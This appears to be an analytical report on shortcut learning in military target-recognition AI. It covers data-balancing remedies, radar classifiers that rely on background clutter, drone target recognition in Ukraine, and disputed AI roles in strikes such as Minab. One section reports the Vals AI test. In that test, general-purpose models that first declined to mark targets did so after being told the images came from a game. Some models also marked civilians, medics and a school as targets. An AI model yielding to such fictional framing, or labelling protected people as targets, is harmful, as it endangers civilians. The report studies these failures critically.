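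Workshop participants also discussed a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area in search of a target. Its designers had trained it to hold fire when it detected a person with arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people signal surrender differently in different cultures. SIPRI recommends training data that represent the place where the weapon will be used, but notes that collecting such data may require more surveillance of the local population.

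### Balancing, reweighting and editing

The most direct remedy is to balance the data so that the marking no longer predicts the label. The worked example has four groups: 475 enemy vehicles with the sign, 25 without it, 10 other vehicles with it and 490 without it. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 40 of the 1,000 images. Collecting more pictures of the rare groups would be better, but those groups are rare partly because examples are hard to find.

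Reweighting keeps all the images and makes the rare ones count for more. Each of the 10 signed non-enemy vehicles would have to count 47.5 times as much as a signed enemy vehicle for the two groups to have equal influence. A widely used method called Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever group has the highest error. It needs a record of each image's marking as well as its label. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that Group DRO remains vulnerable to changes within a rare group. For example, if all 10 vehicles were captured trucks on the same road, the network could learn to recognise the road.

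Delzer and Bender compared several remedies when data are scarce. One task was to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. In the 800 training images, 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others had an opaque watermark, which left only 8 smiling faces without it and 8 unsmiling faces with it. The table gives results on a balanced test for the original model and four of the remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
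|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a balanced subset | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | 56.3% | 4.8% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the watermark | 68.7% | 32.6% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds edited images to the training data | 79.6% | 51.2% |

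The original model scored 94% on validation images, the held-out images that developers use to choose between versions. Those images had the same skew as the training data and only two examples in each rare group. Accuracy on a rare group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single image could change which version looked best. Other studies report larger gains from balancing and reweighting, often on data with hundreds of rare examples.

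The method that did best here, and in six of the nine tests, edits each image until the model's prediction changes. If the edit has changed only the watermark, a teacher gives the new image the original label and adds it to the training data. In these experiments, the teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. A person can easily see whether an edited face is still smiling, but for an edited truck, the teacher would need to know the original vehicle's status from some other source.

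Editing markings out of training pictures has a more basic limit with protective emblems. Suppose an armoured ambulance shares its hull with a troop carrier. If developers erase the ambulance's red crosses, pictures of the two vehicles become nearly identical, though one is labelled protected and the other a lawful target, and no training method can learn the difference from those pictures. Developers would want the model to ignore an army's painted letter but still respond to a red cross, so they have to decide for each marking whether to remove it. An enemy can exploit any marking that the model still uses.

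### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

These remedies also require the developer to know which shortcut to remove. To test what happens when there are two shortcuts, Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to the right. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training data, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, beside them. Country cars appear with rural backgrounds and rural objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 8,000 training images, half of each car type, so the background and the object both mismatch the car in only about 20 images.

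A network with standard training scored 97.6% on the usual mix of images. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading and by 11.2 points when only the object was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69.2 points to about 28%, much worse than guessing, so testing one clue at a time would have missed most of the drop.

The experimenters then balanced the data for the object but not for the background. The network stopped losing accuracy when the object was misleading, but its accuracy loss from a misleading background rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Balancing for the background alone raised the loss from a misleading object from 11.3 to 36.4 points. The network probably relied more on the remaining clue because it still matched the label 95% of the time. An army that trained its classifier to ignore painted letters could therefore end up with one that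 depends more on terrain but still passes the test for letters.

Balancing for both clues worked better, but it left so few images that accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%. Some methods aim to work without records of the shortcut by training a model briefly and treating its mistakes as the rare cases. Their results depended on when this first stage stopped. After one pass through the data, the network relied mainly on the background, so correcting its mistakes strengthened the object shortcut. After two passes, the correction strengthened the background shortcut instead.

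Li and colleagues did better with a method that trains a separate final layer for each kind of edited image and combines their answers. It kept accuracy at 96.7%, which fell by only 5.9 points when both clues were misleading. But the developer must still list the kinds of shortcut in advance, and later work suggests that this list is hard to complete. The measure of feature learning in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another. Adding a second shortcut also doesn't always make a model perform worse. In *MiMu* (2025), models trained with both background and watermark clues did better than those trained with the background clue alone.

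Another recent approach changes what the model learns. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image. The generative classifiers that Li, Kumar and Pathak tested model what images of each class look like, then choose the class that best explains the new image. Such a model must account for the whole image, so it has to keep learning other features after it has learned one that predicts the label. On a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 32.2% with standard training to 79.4%. On satellite images, it rose less, from 27.5% to 35.8%.

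Generative classifiers still need too much computation for most practical uses, and they rely most on whichever features predict the label most consistently. In a simplified experiment, when the researchers made the true feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. This is a serious concern for target classifiers, because a uniform may well be a more consistent clue than anything else in the image that bears on combatant status.

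More data can sometimes help. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the amount of information needed to record its exceptions. In the worked example, 10 times as many vehicles would give the sign rule 350 exceptions instead of 35. A better rule would be no more complicated, so it would be more worth learning. Kasetty and colleagues also found that more data can sometimes lead a network to learn complex but unreliable clues from the surroundings. If annotators had taken every label from the sign, the sign rule would have no exceptions, however many images were added.

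## Radar experiments that separate the vehicle from its background

The best controlled evidence that classifiers of military vehicles take shortcuts comes from radar. Researchers can blank out either the vehicle or the ground around it in a radar image and measure how often a network still names the vehicle correctly.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path into one detailed image. It works at night and through cloud. Each pixel's brightness depends on how strongly that spot reflected the radar pulse. A metal vehicle usually appears as a group of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocked the beam. Radar specialists call the surrounding grass, soil and trees clutter. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition into detection, which finds possible targets in a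 large scene, and classification, which names each one. The experiments on backgrounds mostly test classification, using small images that contain one vehicle each.

### The MSTAR benchmark

Much of this research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images that the US military's research agencies produced in the 1990s. It shows ten vehicles: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. Networks have scored about 99% on this test for several years. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in radar images still use MSTAR.

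The test's weakness is that the training and test images show the same vehicles on much the same ground. The collection covers three grass sites, but Liu and colleagues report that most of the public images come from one of them. If the T-72 stood on taller or wetter grass than the bulldozer, the grass would reflect the radar differently, and the network could use that difference to tell the vehicles apart. The details that could confirm this are not public.

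Researchers have known about the problem for two decades. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 found that several recognition methods scored highly by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. In their 2017 paper *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues cited good scores on images with the targets hidden as a reason to build a new dataset. The following year, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it classified more than 40% of the vehicles correctly.

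Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, adds that MSTAR also makes the task easy by showing each vehicle alone in the centre of its image with little clutter around it. Milligan considers the dataset excellent for learning how to build radar classifiers but poor for checking whether they would work in the field.

### Training without the vehicle

Shaya tested whether newer data and networks had solved the problem. The newer data came from ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. It contains drone-mounted radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil.

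Shaya trained separate networks on four kinds of input and tested each network on the kind it had trained on:

- The whole image.
- The background only, with a blank square over the vehicle.
- The vehicle only, with everything outside such a square blank.
- The position of the square, with no radar image at all.

The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so its size could not reveal whether the vehicle was a car or a truck. Shaya used the last input to check whether the network could identify a vehicle's type from its position in the image. MSTAR did not need this check because its vehicles are always in the centre. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs.

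| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position only | Not tested | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

When a blank square covered all but a 16-pixel border of each 128-pixel MSTAR image, the network still identified the hidden vehicle 73.3% of the time. A smaller square raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the clue was spread across the ground and not just beside the hull. A much simpler network with no training on photographs reached 61.8% from the 16-pixel border.

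The result for ATRNet-STAR is more surprising because its vehicles appear in several scenes. The way the developers divided the images probably explains much of it. A drone recorded each parked vehicle from many directions, and the standard test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing, so very similar pictures of the same patch of ground can end up in both sets. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles between some recordings, but not often, because of the time and cost, so a network could do well by recognising the parking space.

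The vehicle alone was also enough for a high score on both collections. This "vehicle only" input still includes background, since a typical ATRNet-STAR vehicle fills about a third of the square and the rest is nearby ground and shadow. But Shaya cites an earlier MSTAR study by Heiligers and Huizing that separated the vehicle from its surroundings more closely and still reached 97.2%, so the vehicle itself evidently contains enough information to identify its type.

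### How much an ordinary network uses the ground

The 73.3% came from a network that was given only backgrounds, so it measures how much information the ground contains. A network trained on whole images might use less of that information. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. They trained a network on whole MSTAR images and blacked out regions only in the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they removed the vehicle, and almost as far, to 33%, when they removed the background clutter.

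The results differed greatly between vehicles. The network recognised the anti-aircraft gun 99% of the time from the vehicle's own pixels. It recognised the truck 97% of the time from background clutter alone, though Belloni and colleagues suggest that "truck" may have been its default answer when it was uncertain. It never recognised the T-72 when the tank was blacked out, but removing only the clutter also reduced its accuracy on that tank from 97% to 17%.

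The black patches may cause part of these drops, because the network had not seen such patches in training. Replacing the original ground with other ground avoids this problem. When Geng and colleagues did this in MSTAR test images, leaving the vehicle unchanged, accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%, according to Shaya.

A calculation called the Shapley value gives a fuller measure of each region's contribution. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. An MSTAR image has three "players": the vehicle (V), its shadow (S) and the clutter (C). The clutter's share is the average gain from adding it to each combination of the other two, with these weights:

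φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CV) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CVS) − v(VS)]

Here v is the network's result when it sees only the listed regions, and ∅ is an image with all three hidden. The accuracies that Belloni and colleagues measured can serve as an example, if a completely black image is assumed to score 10%:

φ(C) = ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33

The three regions together raise accuracy by 88 points, from 10% to 98%. The clutter accounts for 33 of those points, or about 38% of the gain. The vehicle accounts for about 47% and its shadow for about 15%.

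Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied the formula to eight networks. They used each network's score for the correct vehicle instead of its accuracy, and replaced hidden regions with faint random noise. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four networks it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a developer choosing among the eight by test accuracy would have picked the one that depended most on clutter.

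Li and colleagues traced some of this dependence on the background to brightness. The contrast between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type, but for each type it was much the same in the training and test images. When the researchers broke this pattern by randomly brightening or dimming the ground, the background contributed less to the classifications, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

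Some of the information in the clutter comes from the vehicle itself, so a classifier that uses it isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Radar pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, which puts some information about the vehicle's shape into the pixels around it. A tall vehicle's shadow can also stretch outside the square that Shaya blanked out. When the radar looks down at 15° below the horizontal, a truck three metres high casts a shadow about 11 metres long. Tests in new places help to determine how much this matters, because moving a vehicle changes its background but not its shape.

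### What happened in new scenes

Using the official split of ATRNet-STAR, Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them in the city, factory and woodland. The network trained on whole images scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%. If it had relied mostly on reflections and shadows from the vehicle, it should have kept more of its accuracy in the new scenes.

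The network trained only on vehicles did better, at 30.8%, than the one trained on whole images, and it led in all three new scenes. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary training made the network depend on the ground, because both networks were trained on the vehicles and the one also trained on their surroundings made more mistakes.

The background explains only part of the failure. Whole-image accuracy fell by 74 points, and removing most of the background recovered 8 of them. The vehicle-only network had scored 94.7% on familiar scenes and did far worse on the new ones. Trees and buildings can hide parts of a vehicle, and nearby trees can add reflections to its image. Some of the new ground also remained inside the square. Liu and colleagues' best result in the same test was 33.6%, from a network that also learned to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. A classifier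 that ignored the background completely might still be unreliable in a place it had not seen.

### A model trained on more radar images

One possible remedy is to train on many more radar images before teaching the network any labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *SARATR-X* to build a foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to particular tasks. They hid parts of about 180,000 radar images from 14 collections and trained the model to predict outlines and other features in the missing parts. They chose varied collections partly because MSTAR's backgrounds were linked to its vehicle types.

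Shaya adapted SARATR-X to the same tests and found that it used the background more effectively than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt. The gap appeared in every training run. The two models scored almost the same on whole images, so the usual test score would not have revealed the difference.

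SARATR-X's training data included the MSTAR images, which could have helped it recognise their grass. But ATRNet-STAR was not listed among its training collections, and SARATR-X had an advantage there too. Shaya suggests that a model learns a great deal about terrain by predicting missing parts of radar images, though nobody has tested this explanation. A different way of adapting the model might also narrow the gap.

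In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicles alone. ConvNeXt did better on both, but Liu and colleagues had found SARATR-X slightly ahead on whole images, so the ranking seems to depend on how each model is trained. Neither study found that radar pretraining solved the problem of new scenes. SARATR-X is only one foundation model, and a better one may exist, but a developer could not assume that more data had removed the shortcut.

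### Vehicles missing from some of the training images

Shaya also found a shortcut caused by gaps in the training data. The network trained on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and on another 10 types at only the first angle, and then had to recognise all 40 at the second. The experiment had four rounds, each with a different group of 10, so every type was missing from the second-angle training data once.

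With a 45° difference between the angles, the network recognised the 10 types that had no training images at the second angle 9.0% of the time. When no vehicle type had training images at that angle, it recognised them 22.4% of the time. The 10 types had the same number of training images in both cases, so adding images of the other 30 types made the network worse at recognising these 10. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had seen at the second angle, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned that any image from that angle must show one of those 30. At a 15° difference, the effect almost disappeared.

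Similarly, if an army had pictures of troop carriers in every season but of ambulances only in summer, its classifier might treat snow as evidence that a vehicle is not an ambulance. Shaya describes the errors in the radar experiment as confident identifications of the wrong vehicle. The published figures count the network's answers and do not report its confidence scores, but they show that it named a known vehicle when an analyst would have wanted a warning. Shaya proposes comparing the viewing angle with those in the training images for each vehicle type and sending the image to a person if the gap is large. This would work for angles because the radar operator always knows them, but it would be harder for clothing or paint, which nobody records automatically.

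### From terrain to markings

Radar images record how strongly surfaces reflect microwaves and contain no colour, so a painted letter or a red cross would normally leave no useful trace. The radar studies therefore cannot show that any classifier depends on insignia. Their labels are also vehicle types, which give little information about legal status.

The radar networks were trained on real images of military vehicles with correct labels, but they still learned to use the ground because it happened to match those labels. Camera classifiers learn by the same procedure, often with the same kinds of network. If a painted sign matches the labels as well as the grass did in MSTAR, there is no obvious reason why a camera classifier would learn to use the hull rather than the sign.

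These percentages don't show how much a camera network would depend on markings. It could depend on them much less than the radar classifiers depended on clutter, which fills most of a radar image, because a marking may cover only a small part of one door, or it could depend on them more, because armies design markings to be easy to see. Some reliance on markings may also be reasonable, since markings, unlike the grass around a vehicle, are often real evidence of whose vehicle it is.

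A test for markings would also need different controls. Cropping a photograph to the vehicle removes the terrain but leaves everything painted on the hull, so the test has to alter the marking and keep the rest of the picture the same.

The radar results also look rather encouraging by comparison because the networks had a good alternative to the background shortcut. On familiar ground, the vehicle alone was enough for 98.5% accuracy on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR, so developers could push the networks towards using it by blanking out or varying the background. A photograph of the two FV434s with their emblems covered might contain nothing else that distinguishes them.

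## Evidence from cameras: uniforms, vehicle markings and protected people

Camera images can show the uniforms, armbands and painted crosses that radar misses. In November 2026 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, asked leading models to find military targets in such images. The models often marked civilians, medics and ambulances as targets.

These were general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6, which follow written instructions about text and pictures. With a suitable instruction, they can do a target classifier's job of drawing boxes around the targets in an image, although their developers did not build them for that purpose.

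### The Vals AI test

Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Vals AI's report, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), describes three tasks: finding targets in drone images, surveying a battlefield for people, and marking targets in satellite images of Minab, an Iranian city where a school stands next to a military complex.

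For the drone images, the researchers built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views around it to imitate kamikaze, bomber and observer drones. A neural network then added terrain detail, interference and an on-screen display to make the frames resemble real footage, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*. The researchers gave each model an image and instructed it to box the military targets. Besides soldiers and vehicles, the models often boxed civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

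About half the models named targets straight away, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026). Some others declined at first, but almost all the models named targets after the researchers told them that the picture came from a computer game. The table shows the difference this made. The drone figures come from *AI Against the Rules of War* (Militarnyi, 2026) and *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), and the school figures come from EconoTimes.

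| What the figure counts | Model | Ordinary prompt | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-image answers with at least one target | Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 75% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Satellite trials in which the model marked the school | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

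The drone figures count any answer that marks a target, whether the box is around a tank or a nurse. They measure how willing a model is to answer, and are weak evidence of how well it tells soldiers from civilians. Adding a sentence about a game to the prompt gives GPT-6 Astra no new information about who is in the picture, so its rise from 6% to 92% almost certainly reflects willingness alone.

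The school figures have the same problem. The researchers used real satellite images of the school from 2024 and 2025, before an American strike hit it in February 2026. By then a fence had separated the school from the military complex for several years, and the more detailed images showed children in a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 23 of 32 when told that it was a game. The three OpenAI models never marked it with the ordinary prompt, but did so in roughly a third of trials when told that it was a game. Their zero score with the ordinary prompt does not prove that they recognised a school, because a model that declines to name any target also scores zero.

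How often a model will name targets also changes between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, named at least one target in 6% of satellite trials, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026). A model that names targets so rarely could not have marked the school often, even if it was poor at recognising schools. A fairer comparison would take only the answers that named targets and count how many included the school. Even that would describe one school, in a building that had once belonged to a naval base, and news coverage of the strike may have influenced the newer models' answers about it.

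In the battlefield survey, a model reported whether it could see people in images from an observer drone. Each positive report triggered a simulated strike, after which the model received a picture of the dead and wounded. Most models continued the survey after seeing these pictures. In one run, GPT-6 Astra completed all 30 locations and received 20 such pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in one sequence, but only after eight strikes whose victims included children, people in press or aid vests, and a surrendering soldier.

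The survey tests recognition of status even less than the other tasks do, because the model only had to say whether a person was present. However, in one scenario, the share of sequences in which Opus 5.5 refused to continue fell from about 90% to 20% when the researchers restyled the pictures to look like a computer game, keeping the people and objects recognisable. The people's status had not changed, but refusals may have fallen because the model treated them as fictional.

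### Why a model might mark an ambulance

A model could draw a box around an ambulance and label it a military target for several reasons. In a noisy frame, it may not have detected the red cross. It may have detected the cross but given more weight to the armoured vehicles parked nearby. Or it may have applied the label "military target" to anything that belongs to an army, including army ambulances. More training pictures of ambulances might help if the model missed the cross, but if it applied the label too broadly, the instruction needs to be clearer.

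Vals AI did not try to separate these causes. It states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war, or establish how well the models would work in a real weapon. The results show that current models will mark protected people and vehicles, but they do not provide an error rate that a commander could apply to a particular road or village. The artificial scenes also add some uncertainty, because a network that makes a rendered medic look more realistic could blur the medic's armband.

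The main comparisons in the Vals AI test changed the prompt or the style of the whole picture, not a marking alone. The available accounts of uniform recognition in Ukraine also lack a test that changes only a marking, so they cannot show how much any model's answer depends on insignia.

General-purpose models are also too slow, and need too much computing power, to guide a drone directly. EconoTimes reports that Vals AI considered them impractical for this, but saw a risk that people would use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage for training smaller models. This may be the most important finding for target classifiers, because labels are scarce and expensive, and a general-purpose model can produce them cheaply.

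Suppose a general-purpose model labels 10,000 frames, of which 100 show ambulances, and marks 60 of those ambulances as targets. A small classifier trained on these labels will learn that an ambulance is more likely than not to be a target. If the developers also use the general-purpose model to label their test images, the small classifier's score will rise with each ambulance it labels the same way. The test score would therefore not reveal the problem, which could arise without anyone intending it.

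The ICRC (2024) published a warning on its blog that a system might come to treat all ambulances as targets if enemy fighters misuse one. One picture is unlikely to have that effect on a network trained on thousands of vehicles. But ambulances are rare in combat footage, so a few misused ones could make up a large share of the ambulances in the training data. The risk would be higher if a force updated its model often, mainly with examples from vehicles it had attacked.

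Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models appear in the table, both responded to the findings. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on alignment updates covering drones and drone software. Better refusals would make it harder to get target labels from these models but would not improve their ability to distinguish a medic from a rifleman. A developer could also use a model with downloadable weights instead.

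### Uniform recognition in Ukraine

The models on small attack drones are much simpler. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow who used to advise the Ukrainian government, told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that most attack drones fly only once, so it makes little sense to fit them with an expensive chip and a sophisticated model.

Ukrainian developers reportedly train some of these models to recognise Russian soldiers, using video of Russian troops to teach the software their uniforms and how they move and behave. Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops* summarises this report by the journalist David Kirichenko, who spent weeks at the front. The Saker Scout, a drone already in use, can identify many kinds of target, from armoured vehicles to groups of troops, and sends what it finds to a command post, where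 a person decides what to do.

Movement could be a better clue than clothing, because the law protects people partly according to what they are doing. A soldier who drops a rifle and stands still with raised hands moves differently from one who is advancing, although both wear the same uniform. But a model learns this difference only if the labels distinguish the two. If every Russian soldier in the training video has the label "Russian soldier", the model learns to put surrendering and advancing soldiers in the same class. Movement can also mislead, since civilians under fire run, crouch and take cover much as soldiers do.

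Forces News reports that robot drones succeed about 80% of the time, compared with under 50% for good human pilots and 10% for new ones. These appear to be hit rates, so a strike on the wrong person would count as a success. Forces News gives no figures for how often these drones confuse soldiers with civilians.

Kirichenko also asks what would happen if Russian soldiers changed into civilian clothes to avoid the drones, and concludes that civilians would be in greater danger. Part of the danger is that developers whose model missed soldiers in jeans would likely add pictures of them to the training data under the label "soldier". Unless those pictures also contained a reliable sign of army membership, the retrained model would mark more civilians as soldiers.

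Bondar described a mistake in the other direction, in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died. She did not say whether this happened in a test or on an operation, or what caused it. Similar camouflage, captured equipment or a poor picture could have been the cause. The mistake made the Ukrainians unwilling to leave such decisions to a machine. She said that there were still far too many mistakes and false positives, so a person had to be able to stop a strike, and that the motive was safety more than ethics.

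This kind of mistake is also the easiest for an army to find, because it usually knows where its own soldiers are. If the same software marked a farmer as a Russian soldier, the operator might have nothing to check the answer against, and after a strike there might be nobody to report the mistake. The errors discovered during use therefore probably underrepresent civilians relative to friendly soldiers.

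### Claims about Russian drones

On 2 August 2026 the Russian state outlet RT reported that Russian forces near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, were hitting Ukrainian troops with AI drones that detect Ukrainian uniforms. RT's *Командир Балу* (2026) attributes this to the commander of a transport section with the call sign Balu, but quotes him only as saying that the drones are mostly of the "flying wing" type, with artificial intelligence that works on uniforms and military number plates.

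Kazakov (2026), in *Российские военные атакуют ВСУ дронами с ИИ на краснолиманском направлении*, repeats the same claim about Russian drones on another state outlet, but also quotes what Balu said beforehand, which changes the meaning. Balu's unit delivers food, ammunition and drones to the front. He says that the main danger is enemy drones trying to cut the supply line, explains how his men fight them, and then describes the drones they mostly face. He seems to be talking about Ukrainian drones that look for Russian uniforms and number plates, so both headlines appear to have reversed the two sides.

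On this reading, his words agree with Kirichenko's account of the Ukrainian work but support it only weakly. A driver under attack can see which vehicles the drones hit, but not how the software works. If most vehicles on a supply road are military, drones that attack any truck will seem to be choosing the ones with military plates.

In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russian AI systems can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon, and that Ukraine did not yet use this technology on a large scale, as Skubey (2026) reports in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*. The source is again RT, though a Ukrainian official has little obvious reason to claim falsely that Russia is ahead.

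A weapon is no better proof of combatant status than a uniform, because medics, police officers and hunters may carry weapons and a drone pilot working from a cellar may be unarmed. But a system that looked only for weapons would be less likely than one that looked for uniforms to mark an unarmed civilian in an army jacket as a combatant.

### Choosing a target and following one

Reports of "AI drones" often combine two functions that create very different risks. In the first, a pilot watching the drone's video picks out a vehicle, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it during the final approach, when jamming may cut the radio link. The software has to find the same patch of the image in each frame, but it doesn't need to identify the patch as a tank or a tractor. A person has already judged the vehicle's status. The software can still fail by switching to a neighbouring vehicle.

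In the second, the software searches the scene and chooses what to attack, so the classifier's output determines who is hit. The classifier's dependence on a uniform or a painted letter matters most here, because nobody looks at the target before the strike. Bondar said that two chips, one for recognising targets and one for autonomous flight, would be enough to combine these functions, but that the Ukrainian forces she knew did not allow such a drone to act alone.

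Some descriptions leave unclear whether a person or the drone selects the target. *Гексакоптеры с ИИ вскоре появятся в распоряжении российских бойцов* (2026), from the Russian military television channel Zvezda, describes six-rotor drones that Russian troops expect to receive. Their main task is to lock on to a target set by commanders, "a truck, a pickup or personnel". A commander who chooses one particular truck has selected the target, but if the commander chooses only the category, the drone selects the target by taking the first truck it finds.

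The clearest public allegation that a machine selected its own target concerns a Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine in July 2026. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module that can run neural networks, in the wreckage.

The presence of a Jetson module does not show that the drone selected anything, because the module can just as easily run a program that follows a target chosen by a pilot. Readable code can be more informative, since it may contain the list of categories, the confidence threshold, and the rule for choosing among several detections. If the only category for people was "person", the drone had no means of separating soldiers from civilians, so it could have killed a civilian even if its classifier had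 not learned to rely on uniforms.

Anyone who recovered the network's code and learned values from a captured drone could run the model on new pictures and see how it responds to a soldier, a farmer and a medic. Reading the code would not directly show which features the network uses, because that information is spread across the learned values. Capturing drones may therefore be one of the few ways outsiders can study a fielded classifier without its owner's permission.

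### Kabul, an aid convoy and Minab

Three strikes are often cited in arguments about targeting software. Each hit people or places that should have been safe, and AI's role in each is unproven or disputed.

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a Just Security article on targeting algorithms and protective emblems, opens with this strike. It also describes an Israeli missile that killed a woman and her three granddaughters near the Lebanese border in November 2023, after they too had handled water jugs. The US Air Force's inspector general attributed the Kabul strike to mistakes in carrying it out, confirmation bias and poor communication. People who already expected a bomb interpreted ordinary objects as evidence of one. These are human failings,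 and they give no reason to think that a classifier chose the car.

In April 2024, Israeli forces attacked a World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, killing seven people who worked for the food charity. The vehicles visibly carried the charity's logo. The logo was not a protective emblem, but the law protected the workers as civilians. The logo's presence does not establish that software examined the vehicles or overlooked the logo.

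The attack took place at night, so what the drone's operators could see depended on its camera. A colour camera would clearly show a logo on a car roof in daylight, but a thermal camera records heat and may barely show a printed logo that is the same temperature as the metal around it. Photographs of the vehicles taken the next day cannot show whether the operators could see the logo, though the drone's own recording could. Any mandatory test of whether software recognises emblems would need to include the sensors that forces use at night.

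On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* notes that the school occupied a converted building at a naval base, and criticises Iran for placing children so close to a military site. A Tomahawk normally flies to a location that people have loaded into it, so the person or system that mistook the school for a target probably did so before the launch, not from camera images during the missile's approach.

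The wider campaign did use AI. The Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and it reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know whether Claude had played any part.

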